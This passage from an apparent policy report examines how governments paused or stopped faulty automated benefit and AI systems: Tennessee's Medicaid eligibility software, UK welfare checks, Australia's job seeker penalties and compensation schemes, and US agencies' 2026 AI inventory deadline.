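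In another fault, TennCare merged DiJuana Davis's family with a different family when it moved its records into TEDS, because both had the same case number in the old system. TEDS then sent her letters to the wrong address. She never received its requests for information, so she did not answer them, and on 26 August 2019 she and her five children lost their coverage. Davis found out three days later when she rang the call centre. She could not have a medically necessary operation that TennCare had already approved.

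TennCare had no way of knowing which other families it had sorted wrongly. It relied on them to appeal or apply again, although its notices and rules made that harder. The notices said that TennCare had looked at other kinds of coverage for the person, which the judge found misleading. They did not mention that someone who sent missing documents within 90 days could have the decision reconsidered. TennCare also refused to make an exception or grant a hearing just because someone said a letter had never arrived, which might be the only argument a family in Davis's position had.

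The lawsuit dates from 2020, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Federal Judge in Tennessee Sides with Individuals Terminated from Medicaid* (2024). In March 2020, pandemic rules halted most terminations, which gave people much of the protection the plaintiffs wanted from the court. TennCare repaired some of TEDS during this period. It began asking the Social Security Administration to confirm that a person's federal payments had stopped before acting on that information.

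Terminations resumed on 1 April 2023. Less than seven weeks later, TennCare warned Patrick Guyton, a disabled man who still qualified, that his coverage would soon end. An employee had looked in the usual place in TEDS for the marker showing his category, found nothing and failed to check the other places. The mistake was partly human, but the employee made it because TEDS still did not show the marker where staff expected it.

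The trial took place in November 2023, and the judge ruled on 26 August 2024, more than five years after TEDS went live. The plaintiffs won at least part of their argument on ten of the fifteen issues. The judge found that programming errors and design defects had kept TennCare from consistently considering every category under which someone might qualify. He also wrote that the agency "sat on its hands for months" before fixing system-wide errors, as quoted in the *Case Explainer* (2024) from the National Health Law Program, one of the organisations that brought the case.

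Even this ruling did not stop anything by itself. According to Fierce Healthcare's *TennCare violated healthcare rights of Tennessee Medicaid beneficiaries, judge rules*, the judge had put off deciding whether the state could afford an injunction, and the two sides went into mediation. The US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee agreed in its *Agreed Order Granting Motion to Alter or Amend the Judgment* (2024) that its decision was neither final nor appealable.

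The plaintiffs wanted TennCare to restore coverage to people who had lost it, and to end nobody's coverage without first considering every category and giving proper notice. They had not asked the judge to switch TEDS off. CMS required similar steps of the states with the household fault. But CMS asked each state to test its own system for one known fault, and it could threaten the state's funding. The court had to establish what had gone wrong in a large system, over TennCare's objections, before it could consider a remedy.

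### Two British departments

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses software to flag suspicious claims for Universal Credit, the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes. It used to suspend payments on every flagged claim. On 22 January 2024 Neil Couling, a senior official, told MPs: "We used to suspend all the cases and now we don't suspend." He said the department had changed its approach after feedback from claimants and elected representatives, according to Big Issue's *DWP should never use AI to suspend benefit claims, experts insist*.

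A department spokesperson said that a member of staff had always made the final decision on fraud or error. That may be true, but under the old policy claimants lost the money before anyone made that decision. The new policy ended the automatic suspension but kept the software in use.

Staff could still suspend claims themselves. Jamie Thunder of the anti-poverty charity Z2K said these suspensions could last for months, even while the claimant was sending in the evidence the department had asked for. Claimants could formally challenge a decision to close their claim, but not a suspension.

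HMRC, by contrast, could halt its child benefit checks completely in October 2025, because the software that matched travel records did not make payments. The Home Office had sent HMRC 40,537 matches. After early checks and the enquiries HMRC had already opened, more than 14,000 were still waiting when it stopped. If eligible families made up the same share of these as of the cases HMRC did open, the halt saved over 8,000 families from losing their payments without warning.

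The results are now almost complete. In a letter to MPs, HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), reported that by 27 July about 14,400 of the 23,800 families had proved eligible and 9,300 had not. In Northern Ireland, 744 of the 826 families (90%) were eligible. Some errors were unrelated to the Irish border. The travel data included bookings that people never used, and HMRC stopped the payments of one family whose child had had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*.

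HMRC restored the payments quickly once it began doing so in bulk. In November 2025 Marks told MPs that it had restored more than 3,600, and by January it had restored about 17,000, according to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026). Since only about 14,400 families eventually proved eligible, HMRC seems to have restored payments to about 2,500 that did not qualify. At the rate for one child, that would have cost about £68,000 a week, which was modest given that the other families got their money back before they had finished proving their eligibility.

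When HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, it introduced a month's notice, which is a partial stop. Its cost can be estimated for 100 matched families with one child each, assuming that 61 are eligible and 39 are not, as in the first rollout. A month's benefit for one child is about £117.

**Payments to ineligible families if HMRC waits a month: 39 × £117 ≈ £4,600**

**Payments withheld from eligible families if it doesn't: 61 × £117 ≈ £7,100**

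HMRC can try to reclaim money wrongly paid to someone who has moved abroad, though this may be difficult. When it stopped payments to an eligible family, it backdated them once the family had proved its case. But eligible families need the money that month, and many families in the first rollout waited longer than a month to get it back.

The delay has not prevented HMRC from finding ineligible claims. By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, almost half of which concerned people who did not qualify. That share could still change considerably. In the first rollout it rose from 8% in December to 41% in February because ineligible cases took longer to settle.

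### Testing the case for a partial stop

The main argument for partial stops is that the agency can keep paying people while it looks for the fault. In Medicaid, for example, states kept approving applications and renewing coverage while they paused terminations. Partial stops can also be quick. CMS gave the states two weeks to report, and DWP's change needed little more than a decision to stop suspending every flagged claim. Officials are probably also more willing to agree to a pause that does not require them to admit that the whole system has failed.

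When a state pauses terminations, people who no longer qualify keep their benefits and a backlog of eligibility checks builds up. In CMS's example, a state that paused renewals for two months could finish its post-pandemic checks in August 2024 instead of June. After the three-year pause, Tennessee had about 1.7 million people to insure, up from 1.4 million, though some of the increase presumably came from people who still qualified. A longer pause leaves the agency with more decisions to make when it ends, which increases its need for the software that caused the problems.

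A common objection to pausing penalties is that the fault goes unfixed once there is less pressure to fix it. This was true of the pandemic pause. HMRC did better by changing its process before restarting, but it mostly added checks around the travel data, which still include journeys that people planned but never made. Marks now expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million originally forecast, although HMRC had told the National Audit Office that long-term savings would stay broadly the same. HMRC and the Home Office are considering checking for absences over a longer period to make up some of the shortfall.

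They have reason to be careful with that change. In the first rollout, the period grew from 12 months to five years without HMRC planning it, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. The longer period made the match more likely to pick out families for an absence that had ended before their child was born. Marks says that HMRC will exclude absences from before the benefit award and avoid investigating people twice for the same trip. Those safeguards address known mistakes, but a longer period may well produce new ones.

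The other objection, that people can suffer the same harm by another route, is harder to answer. Medicaid recipients still lost coverage over unreturned forms, and staff still suspended Universal Credit claimants' payments. An agency can reduce this problem by pausing the step at which a person first loses money or care, whether staff or software takes it. If HMRC had paused only its final decisions to end eligibility in October 2025, the families would still have been without their payments, because it had withheld them before making those decisions.

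The condition for ending a pause also matters. The pandemic pause ended on a set date, regardless of whether a state's software worked. In August 2023, CMS required states to keep their safeguards in place until they had finished the repairs, which gave states that wanted to resume normal terminations a reason to finish quickly. If CMS had set the same condition before 1 April, states would have had to show that their systems could assess a child's eligibility separately from the household's before they resumed any terminations.

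## Australia's paused job seeker penalties, 2018 to 2026

In July 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) began pausing penalties that cut or cancelled job seekers' payments. In August 2025 its secretary, the department's most senior official, promised not to restart any of them until the department could clearly demonstrate that the process complied with the law (*Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report*, 2025). DEWR restarted two of the paused powers on 26 October 2026 and expects to restart the rest in early 2027.

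### Demerits, zones and penalties

People who receive JobSeeker Payment, the main Australian unemployment benefit, must do tasks called mutual obligations, such as applying for a set number of jobs and attending appointments. Contracted organisations called employment services providers set these tasks for about 70% of job seekers and judge whether the tasks have been done. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) writes the rules. Services Australia, a separate agency, pays the benefit and imposes the financial penalties. Since 1 July 2018 they have all worked under the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system of escalating penalties that runs largely on software.

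Dean, an invented job seeker, starts in the Green Zone. He misses an appointment, his provider decides he had no valid reason, and he gets a demerit, which moves him to the Warning Zone. After a third demerit, the provider interviews him to check whether he can manage his tasks. After a fifth within six months, Services Australia makes its own check. If it finds he can't manage his tasks, he returns to the Green Zone with no demerits. If it finds he can, he enters the Penalty Zone. His first failure there costs him one week's payment, and his second costs him two weeks'. A third ends his payment, and he has to wait four weeks and apply again.

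Dean can also lose his payment more quickly. In the first two zones, the system suspends his payment if he doesn't give a reason or do what his provider asks within five business days of missing a task. In the Penalty Zone, it suspends the payment immediately. Dean gets the money back when he reconnects with his provider, but if he hasn't done so within four weeks, the system cancels the payment, however few demerits he has.

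People live on these payments. In 2025 most recipients got between $715.10 and $836.50 a fortnight, while the poverty line for a single adult was about $978, according to research that the Commonwealth Ombudsman cites.

### From "must" to "may"

Until 2022, the word "must" in the Social Security (Administration) Act required an official to cancel a job seeker's payment if the official found no reasonable excuse for a third failure in the Penalty Zone. Software that cancelled the payment as soon as the official recorded the failure therefore produced the result the law required.

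On 8 April 2022 an amendment replaced "must" with "may", so officials also had to decide whether cancellation was an appropriate response to the person's failure. The government's explanatory memorandum gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day. The software did not provide for this decision, and officials did not make it. From then on every cancellation for persistent failures was unlawful, including those that a careful official would have made anyway.

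DEWR's policy staff thought the new wording would give existing practice better legal support, and the department did not intend it to change how anyone worked. In April 2021 Services Australia asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and called a meeting on the subject "critically important". After the meeting DEWR repeated that it expected no changes to processes, and Services Australia raised no further concerns. DEWR's policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew how much of the process was automatic. The lawyers had never designed the wording to support automated decisions, and they assumed that the policy staff understood its implications.

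### Why the quality checks missed the fault

DEWR tested each software release against its business rules, the department's own description of what the system should do. It had not changed its processes after the amendment, so the software still matched those rules. Services Australia had a quality system that looked for decisions without support in the legislation, and DEWR could ask the agency for case studies of penalties, but the staff responsible for both believed that automatic cancellation was lawful. To find the fault, somebody had to compare the amended section with a description of what the software did, and none of the checks that the agencies described to the Ombudsman clearly required this.

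DEWR's staff did find coding errors, because the errors broke the department's own rules. In April 2020 they noticed that since 2018 the system had been keeping some people in the Penalty Zone too long, and in June 2021 they found a second error with the same effect. The errors affected about 1,165 people. DEWR released fixes in August and September 2023, more than three years after it found the first error.

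The fixes caused a third error. When someone removed a demerit from a person's record, the system failed to take that person out of the Penalty Zone, and it imposed 99 wrong penalties on 73 people. DEWR corrected this in April 2024. The next month its staff found a fourth error, dating from 2018, in which the system had moved 88 people into the Penalty Zone before Services Australia had finished assessing them.

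If DEWR had paused penalties while it checked the 2023 fixes, nobody would have lost money because of the third error. When an agency keeps imposing penalties while it repairs the system, claimants can wrongly lose money if the repair is faulty.

### Ten months from warning to pause

Outside lawyers raised the problem with automatic cancellations in September 2023. DEWR took almost six weeks to formally request advice, received a draft in March 2024, and paused the cancellations on 4 July. It acted before receiving the final advice in September, so it could have paused them earlier.

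The cost of the delay can be estimated, because the Ombudsman counted 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people, over 117 weeks. If the rate was steady:

**985 ÷ 117 ≈ 8.4 cancellations a week**

**8.4 × 42 weeks between warning and pause ≈ 350 cancellations**

Between 110 and 150 of those came after the draft advice, depending on when in March it arrived. Stopping at the first warning would have cost the government only about $500,000 in extra payments, even if all 350 people would also have lost four weeks' payment under a lawful decision.

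The July pause also left the four-week reconnection rule in force. The 45 people whose payments the system cancelled before the second pause, on 24 September, lost them under that rule. That number is hard to reconcile with the usual volume. *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026), a joint statement with four other groups, reports more than 80,000 cancellations in a single year before the pause, under the rules that have now returned. (Centrelink is the Services Australia programme that pays benefits.) At that rate the system would have cancelled about 18,000 payments in the 12 weeks between the two pauses. The 45 may be people whom the first pause should have protected, but the Ombudsman does not explain how they differed from the others.

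DEWR did not announce the pause in July 2024. Its staff first briefed the Ombudsman on 27 November, almost five months later, and the next day it mentioned the pause in a quarterly data release. DEWR had known of the risk since September 2023, but it claimed in the release that it had discovered the problem in July 2024 and "immediately stopped" the cancellations. The secretary described the problem to a Senate committee in February 2025, and the department began writing to the people affected in June, 11 months after the pause.

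### The pauses spread

In March 2025 DEWR paused two more kinds of penalty. The faults behind them affected more than 10,000 people, according to the Australian Council of Social Service, an anti-poverty group (ACOSS, 2025). DEWR's secretary, Natalie James, wrote in *Secretary’s statement updating on the progress of assurance reviews* (2025) that she had a duty to deal urgently with any reasonable concerns she had about whether the system was lawful. By that standard, the lawyers' warning of September 2023 might well have been enough to trigger that duty. A further pause in July 2025 covered people who refused a job.

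| Penalty | Paused | Position at the end of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation for persistent failures | 4 July 2024 | Paused |
| Cancellation for not reconnecting within four weeks | 24 September 2024 | Resumed 26 October 2026 |
| Cancellation for leaving a job or losing it through misconduct | 5 March 2025 | Paused |
| Loss of one or two weeks' payment for persistent failures | 6 March 2025 | Paused |
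| Suspension for refusing a job | 5 July 2025 | Resumed 26 October 2026 |
| Cancellation for refusing a job | 5 July 2025 | Paused |
| Suspension for other missed tasks | Never | In use throughout |

Payment suspensions, in the last row, affect the most people. The Antipoverty Centre calculates in *Damning Ombudsman report shows government must stop Centrelink payment suspensions* that providers and the system issued nearly 350,000 suspensions in the first three months of 2025, to more than 280,000 of the roughly 800,000 people with obligations. DEWR left suspensions in place because people get their payments back when they re-engage. That limits the loss, but people whose rent is due during a suspension still have to find the money on time.

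DEWR told the Ombudsman in 2025 that it was pausing the cancellations manually, so staff presumably had to keep intervening. In October that year, the department was still strengthening its checks that the pauses remained in place, according to its *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program*.

On 7 February 2025, seven months into the pause, Services Australia was still sending job seekers a letter warning that their next failure might end their payment, so they had little chance of knowing that the pause protected them. DEWR did not revise its guidelines for providers until about June.

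Some people also lost payments for reasons the pauses probably didn't cover. *An Australian's Struggle for Support in a System Primed to Punish* (O'Donovan, 2026) describes how officials granted a man's claim on 21 July 2025, then cancelled it two days later because he had not agreed to a Job Plan (the list of his tasks) within 28 days of an interview. Officials often treat a Job Plan as a condition of getting the benefit, so the cancellation may not have counted as a penalty.

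### An assurance review that could give no assurance

DEWR hired the consulting firm Deloitte to check whether the rules in its software followed from law and policy. Deloitte finished its report in June 2025 and reissued it later that year after correcting some false references. It found that the system had become increasingly unstable and that successive changes had produced unexpected effects. Deloitte could not vouch for the integrity of the system's decisions. It also found that the software applied penalties and suspensions automatically "without sufficient safeguards" (quoted in ACOSS, 2025).

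Deloitte did not examine Services Australia's systems or decisions made by people, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025). The unlawful cancellations had arisen at the point where an official's decision passed into software, so a review of one department's code could not have cleared the whole framework even if the code had been sound.

### Compensation for the first group

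DEWR reviewed each cancellation affecting the 964 people and offered money only where it thought the person would have kept the payment under a lawful decision. It argued that the government's compensation scheme required it to assess each person's actual loss.

By 1 December 2025 the department had recommended compensation for 651 people, at an average of $1,438, and 604 had received it, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the second report on the affair. The average is almost exactly four weeks' benefit at the lowest of the usual rates, so people got back little more than the payment they had missed. They could claim separately for other losses, such as late fees or interest on borrowed money, but nobody had done so.

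The department approved 603 people using only its own records. It invited the other 361 to send more information, and 54 replied. Of those, 37 (more than two thirds) were successful. The people who replied probably had better cases than the 307 who didn't, but if even a third of those 307 had a good case, that would be about 100 people.

The Ombudsman concluded that this approach was neither fair nor reasonable. The first letter did not tell people when or why the department had cancelled their payment, although some had to remember events from more than three years earlier. Of the 964 people, 46% were First Nations people, who made up about 16% of job seekers using providers. A recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy, applied to 24% of the 964.

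DEWR was right that some of these people would have lost their payment under a lawful decision. But paying the average amount to all 313 who got nothing would have cost about $450,000, which seems a modest sum to spare people in such circumstances from having to prove what they had lost through an agency's mistake.

### The decisions that led to the Penalty Zone

In his second investigation, the Ombudsman also looked at how people had reached the point of cancellation. All 964 had a provider. Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures that providers had reported against people in the Penalty Zone between April 2022 and July 2024, and rejected 27% of them after talking to the job seeker. About a fifth of the rejections were due to a medical condition, and another fifth to confusion about the requirement, such as going to the right place on the wrong day.

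DEWR's own desk reviews removed between 17% and 19% of the failures it examined at earlier stages. Errors at that rate add up, because it normally takes five demerits to reach Services Australia's check. If each demerit had an 18% chance of being wrong, and the errors were independent, then:

**1 − 0.82⁵ ≈ 63% of people with five demerits would have at least one wrong one**

Errors are probably not independent, since one careless provider can issue all five, so the true share is likely to be lower. The department's reviews also caught some errors in time. Services Australia's check is a stronger safeguard. Between July and September 2024, the agency assessed 3,820 people and found that 51% could not meet the requirements in their Job Plans. In about 60% of those cases, the reason was something the person had only just disclosed. The Ombudsman noticed that the outcome depended heavily on how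 well people could speak up for themselves.

This limits what fixing the last step can achieve. An official with discretion to spare someone needs the facts on file to use it well, and the Ombudsman found that providers' notes were often minimal and generic. Providers also faced few consequences for mistakes. Over the same two years or so, DEWR issued them 11 warning notices and one performance improvement plan. In 2023-24 alone, providers issued 1,373,295 suspensions to job seekers.

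The Ombudsman recommended that people in the Penalty Zone get the same five days' grace before a suspension as everyone else. Services Australia did not accept this, saying the policy was DEWR's to decide. DEWR accepted the recommendations "as they pertain to the department", according to its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025).

### A fault two days long

The four-week reconnection rule had a different fault, which DEWR identified in late September 2024. The system counted the 28 days from the notice of the missed task instead of from the later notice telling the person to reconnect. If someone received the first notice on 1 March and the second on 3 March, they should have had until 31 March to reconnect, but the system would have cancelled their payment on 29 March.

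The fault was much smaller for each person than the one behind the 964 cancellations, but it affected far more people. Economic Justice Australia, a network of legal centres that help with welfare cases, estimated that about 310,000 people had lost payments illegally. The estimate is plausible, since DEWR dates the problem from December 2020, and 80,000 cancellations a year from then until the pause would total about 300,000.

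Many of the 310,000 people would not have reconnected in the last two days either, so not all of them were necessarily worse off. DEWR points out that it contacted people up to four times over about four weeks, and that a large majority of those who did not reconnect reported having a job three months later. People who had lost their home or phone were presumably less likely to report anything, so the department's figure may be too favourable. Even so, if only 1% of the 310,000 would have reconnected in the missing two days, 3,100 people lost their payments because of the fault, more than three times as many as in the first group.

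The government set aside $44 million in December 2025 for system repairs, human decision-makers and some compensation, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026). In October 2026, DEWR began inviting people in batches to apply for compensation under a new process. DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* says a written statement will usually be enough for lost benefit, and for other financial losses of up to $250. Larger claims need documents. The department aims to decide within 90 days.

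This scheme is easier than the first in some ways, because people can describe all their losses before DEWR decides. But everyone now has to apply. In the first scheme, DEWR approved most of the successful cases from its own records, and only 15% of the people it wrote to for information replied. The new scheme also excludes stress, anxiety and humiliation unless they are connected to a personal injury it is compensating, although the Ombudsman had named stress and trauma among the losses DEWR should consider.

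Compensation for early cancellations covers decisions up to 31 December 2025, 15 months after DEWR paused such cancellations. The department may have chosen that end date for convenience, or to cover any cancellations made despite the pause.

### The restart

Simon Duggan, the department's secretary by August 2026, announced in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that two powers would return on 26 October if system tests and other checks showed that decisions would follow the law. DEWR also had to finish its software changes, improve the guidance for decision-makers and add safeguards. According to DEWR, Duggan confirmed the restart on 19 October and it went ahead a week later.

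The remaining penalties need more work because the government has promised that people will take part in key decisions and use discretion where the law requires it. Duggan told a Senate committee that the timetable for these penalties was longer because of their "greater complexity", Shepparton News reported. He expected the penalties to return in the first quarter of 2027.

Resuming the penalties in this order makes technical sense, because a programmer can correct a date calculation, whereas discretion requires trained officials with time to look at each case. But DEWR has therefore started with the penalty that affects the most people. Before the pauses, the system cancelled about 440 payments a year for persistent failures, compared with the roughly 80,000 that welfare groups cite for the penalty now resumed. The Ombudsman's recommendation not to resume until the department had corrected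 its errors formally covered only the cancellations for persistent failures.

The Antipoverty Centre (2026) says in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* that the resumed rules still allow the system to cancel a payment without human oversight. The criticism has some basis, because the department's promise of more human involvement concerns the penalties that remain paused. A person might find out that a job seeker who hadn't answered four messages was in hospital. The department would need enough staff to make such enquiries tens of thousands of times a year.

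### The safeguard parliament asked for

The same Act that changed "must" to "may" required DEWR's secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework, but set no deadline. These binding rules on the use of technology in employment services had to cover fair procedure, human rights, privacy and accessibility, and keep the technology transparent and unbiased.

DEWR worked on draft rules in 2022 and 2023, then put them aside after the Robodebt inquiry so that they would fit a planned government-wide approach to automated decisions. The Ombudsman thought DEWR should have made the rules and revised them later if necessary. He thought they could have reduced the risk of the unlawful cancellations because they required quality checks on the design of automated processes. DEWR replied that many of the protections already existed in practice, but the existing checks had not detected the fault for 17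 months.

The department consulted the public on a new draft of the framework in September 2026 and was still considering the responses when the penalties returned. It had restarted automated cancellations without the framework, four and a half years after parliament required it. Cassandra Goldie, ACOSS's chief executive, made this one of her main objections.

The five groups behind the October statement sit on the department's reference group for the framework. They said that DEWR had not adequately shown how it would prevent unlawful decisions, and that it had left many of their questions unanswered, including whether the suspensions were lawful. They also warned that people routinely waited more than three hours on the department's helpline. Under the rule's four-week limit, a person who can't get through may run out of time while trying to comply. The groups want the government to abolish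 the whole framework, including suspensions.

DEWR responds that it has tested the process and will tell people more clearly what they have to do. It has trained providers and published *Targeted Compliance Framework resources for participants* (2026), which include diagrams of what happens after a missed appointment or a refused job. These should help people who read them, but they are less useful to people who have stopped opening letters, who are also the people the reconnection rule is most likely to affect.

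The day after the restart, The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) reported that the Antipoverty Centre had published a guide to help people challenge their providers. No count of the new cancellations seems to have appeared by early December, and it would have been too soon for a useful one because a person whose payment stopped on 26 October had until at least 23 November to reconnect. DEWR released its July to September 2024 figures about two months after the quarter ended. On the same schedule, the first results of the restart would come out around the end of February 2027, when the department plans to be bringing back the remaining penalties.

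## The April 2026 deadline for United States agencies

OMB's 2025 memo gave US federal agencies until 3 April 2026 to document the minimum practices for each high-impact use of AI or discontinue it, whether or not anyone had found a fault. Australia's employment department had paused its penalties after lawyers pointed out a fault, and most known stops of benefit systems followed a lawsuit, a bad audit or a run of complaints. The deadline was therefore a rare test of whether a rule alone could stop a system.

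Agencies had a lot left to do. Their 2025 inventories, most of them published in early 2026, listed about 3,600 uses of AI, including 445 labelled high-impact. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some required information about safeguards.

### What agencies reported in April

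FedScoop, which covers federal technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done. Its article, *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, names 15 of them, and their answers fall into five groups.

| Outcome | Example | What happens to the AI | What happens to the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Veterans Affairs, 90 uses | Keeps running | Agency records them as in place |
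| Shutdown | A State Department pilot | Stops | No longer needed |
| Reclassification | A records system at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Keeps running | No longer compulsory |
| Waiver | A document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory | Keeps running | Agency may skip the waived one |
| No public update | Homeland Security, Justice, HHS, Transportation, Commerce | Unknown | Unknown |

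Veterans Affairs had the most work. It filled in nine fields about safeguards for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include helping doctors review colonoscopies. It retired four other uses or moved them back to development.

The Department of Labor said it had "paused or discontinued" any use that did not meet the standards. The statement does not show how many tools it stopped, if any. Labor had not marked risk levels in its previous inventory, so people outside the department cannot find out what it stopped by comparing that inventory with the new one. The new inventory lists a single high-impact use, a program that removes personal details from data.

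Some agencies seem to have continued high-impact uses without all the required safeguards. NASA told FedScoop that its only high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its own inventory listed the monitoring as still in development and the independent review as incomplete. The EPA's one deployed high-impact use had not met all the requirements either. Under the memo, the EPA should have stopped that use or waived the missing practices. NASA should have done the same if its use was in regular operation. The State Department's two remaining high-impact uses had no entry for appeals, but this may be allowed, since OMB requires appeals only "when appropriate". FedScoop reports no consequences for any of the three agencies.

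Waivers were very rare. The Los Alamos waiver is odd because the Department of Energy waived the independent review for a tool it did not consider high-impact, and such tools need no waiver. Agencies probably had little reason to ask for more waivers, because reclassifying a tool takes less paperwork.

### What a completed form shows

A filled-in field may give very little information. In January, Homeland Security's entry for a licence plate reader had "in-progress" in every safeguard field. In July the department wrote that an appeal process was "not applicable" to an airport screening tool, although Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thought the tool could lead to someone being detained or unable to travel.

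Even a true and complete entry can describe a safeguard that doesn't work. Australia's employment department could truthfully have reported that it tested every software release while its system was unlawfully cancelling people's payments. To judge an appeal process, a reader needs to know how many people appealed, how long they waited and how many won. The inventories rarely have room for these figures. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* describes the typical entry as a single sentence.

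Auditors have found problems with the lists too. In 2024 GAO recommended that Homeland Security start verifying the accuracy of its entries, and the department agreed. In February 2026 GAO found that the department's January inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). The article adds that the entries give little information about how well the immigration enforcement tools perform. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, concluded that the department had not met even the administration's minimal standards of transparency. The verdicts may differ because GAO checked whether the required information was present, while Levinson-Waldman and Stafford considered what the public could learn from it.

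GAO also criticised the Small Business Administration (SBA) for publishing its first inventory years late, FedScoop reports. The SBA had used machine learning since at least 2021 to look for fraud in pandemic loan programmes, and later discontinued the tool. For years, applicants had no official list where they could have found the tool.

### Benefit systems in the inventories

The deadline covered few of the systems that decide whether someone gets a benefit. The Labor Department oversees unemployment insurance and the Agriculture Department oversees food aid, but states run both programs, and the memo does not bind states. This probably explains how the Labor Department could list only one high-impact use without obviously misclassifying anything. FedScoop's survey article gives no result for the Agriculture Department or the Social Security Administration.

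Social Security matters more here because it pays benefits itself. Brookings counts 17 uses there that support services and benefits processing, about half of the agency's inventory. Neither Brookings nor FedScoop reports that the agency stopped any of them.

An older inventory from the Social Security Administration (2024) describes Quick Disability Determinations, a model that scores new disability claims using data from millions of past applications. It identifies claims that staff will very probably approve and that have readily available medical evidence, so staff can handle them first. The model doesn't reject claims, and if the agency switched it off, the strongest claims would wait longer. But people with low scores stay in the slower queue, which can be serious for someone who can't work. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether that makes the model high-impact.

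The agency also plans to use AI to help with increasingly complex medical records, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*. If such a tool pointed examiners to the relevant passages, they could easily check the ones it found but would have to read the whole file to notice any it missed.

HHS listed nearly 450 AI uses and called two of them high-impact, while Veterans Affairs gave that label to 59% of its uses, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* One of the two HHS uses is meant to verify the identity of adults who want to care for unaccompanied migrant children. The other is a test of an identity-checking tool in a system that supports eligibility workers. HHS says the tool will "make the adjudication decision" under a set of business rules, but doesn't specify which decision.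 It lists the tool as not yet deployed, but also says a contractor began using it in 2024.

HHS plans another tool that would do "the first cut at scoring" essays from nursing scholarship applicants. In 2024 the department put this tool in the riskier category. A year later it did not even list the tool as presumed high-impact, although a low score could presumably keep someone from getting a scholarship.

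HHS's tools are also hard to follow from one year to the next. FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’* notes that the department gave its 2025 entries no unique identifiers. If a tool disappears from the list, a reader may not be able to tell whether HHS withdrew it or renamed it.

### Reclassification as a way out

In 2025, agencies listed 110 AI uses as presumed high-impact but found not to be, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. That is about one for every four uses labeled high-impact. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Among these, 175 uses that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024 kept a high-impact label, 32 lost it, and eight others gained it. Agencies explained more than half of the downgrades by saying that the AI was not a principal basis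 for a decision.

The usual argument for not classing a system as high-impact is that a person looks at its output before anything happens. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026), an opinion article, replies that the AI has already determined what that person will look at. Homeland Security says its automated border towers are not high-impact because the AI "merely alerts" agents that it has detected something. But the agents can't watch the whole border, so they go to the places the alerts identify.

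The same reply applies to fraud models in benefits. An investigator in Rotterdam could clear an innocent person whom the model had ranked highly, but only after the city had investigated them. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would be easier to apply, but it might also cover the search box a caseworker uses to find a file.

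### Homeland Security's late update

Homeland Security, one of the five departments without an update in April, posted one in July. It had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days at the time of the survey, which may explain some of the delay. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* found that the department had by then filled in most of the missing safeguard fields. The department may have had the safeguards in place since April and reported them late, or it may have used some of these tools for three months without them.

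The department also retired three high-impact uses. One detected people in distress in the water, and another screened job applicants' résumés. The third, the "Hurricane Score", had been used since 2019 to rate immigrants living in the community during their cases. Scores ran from one to five, with a higher score meaning that the person was predicted to be more likely to disappear. Of the systems known to have been stopped, this one is the most similar to a benefit fraud score. FedScoop reports no official reason for ending it and no review of the people it had scored. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that it had not helped in the way the department intended.

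Other changes are harder to defend. Immigration and Customs Enforcement returned the licence plate reader to pilot status, which can exempt it from the minimum practices, and deleted its safeguard fields, although the department had reported that the tool had been operational since September 2025. Customs and Border Protection reclassified an identity tool for travellers as not high-impact without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguard information it had already published. Such deletions can leave readers without the evidence they need to question a downgrade.

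A new departmental directive that took effect in September lets the chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its prohibitions. Bowman objected that these waivers need no independent review and have no expiry date, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). The waivers must still be consistent with government-wide policy, so the duty to report waivers of the minimum practices to OMB should still apply.

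### The agencies' best case

Some of the reclassified uses probably never belonged in the high-impact category. The two at Energy were Copilot for Microsoft 365 and Copilot Studio, general office tools at a national laboratory, and an appeal process would make little sense for software that drafts emails. Agencies also moved some tools into the high-impact category, as Homeland Security did with its airport screening tool.

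A tool's function can also change. In 2024, HHS described a tool that would recommend which reports about the safety of migrant children staff should read first. A very similar entry for 2025 mentions only extracting facts from the reports and checking that the reports are complete. HHS was right to reconsider the label if it removed the ranking from the tool, since that made the tool less risky, but the risk is unchanged if HHS only edited the description.

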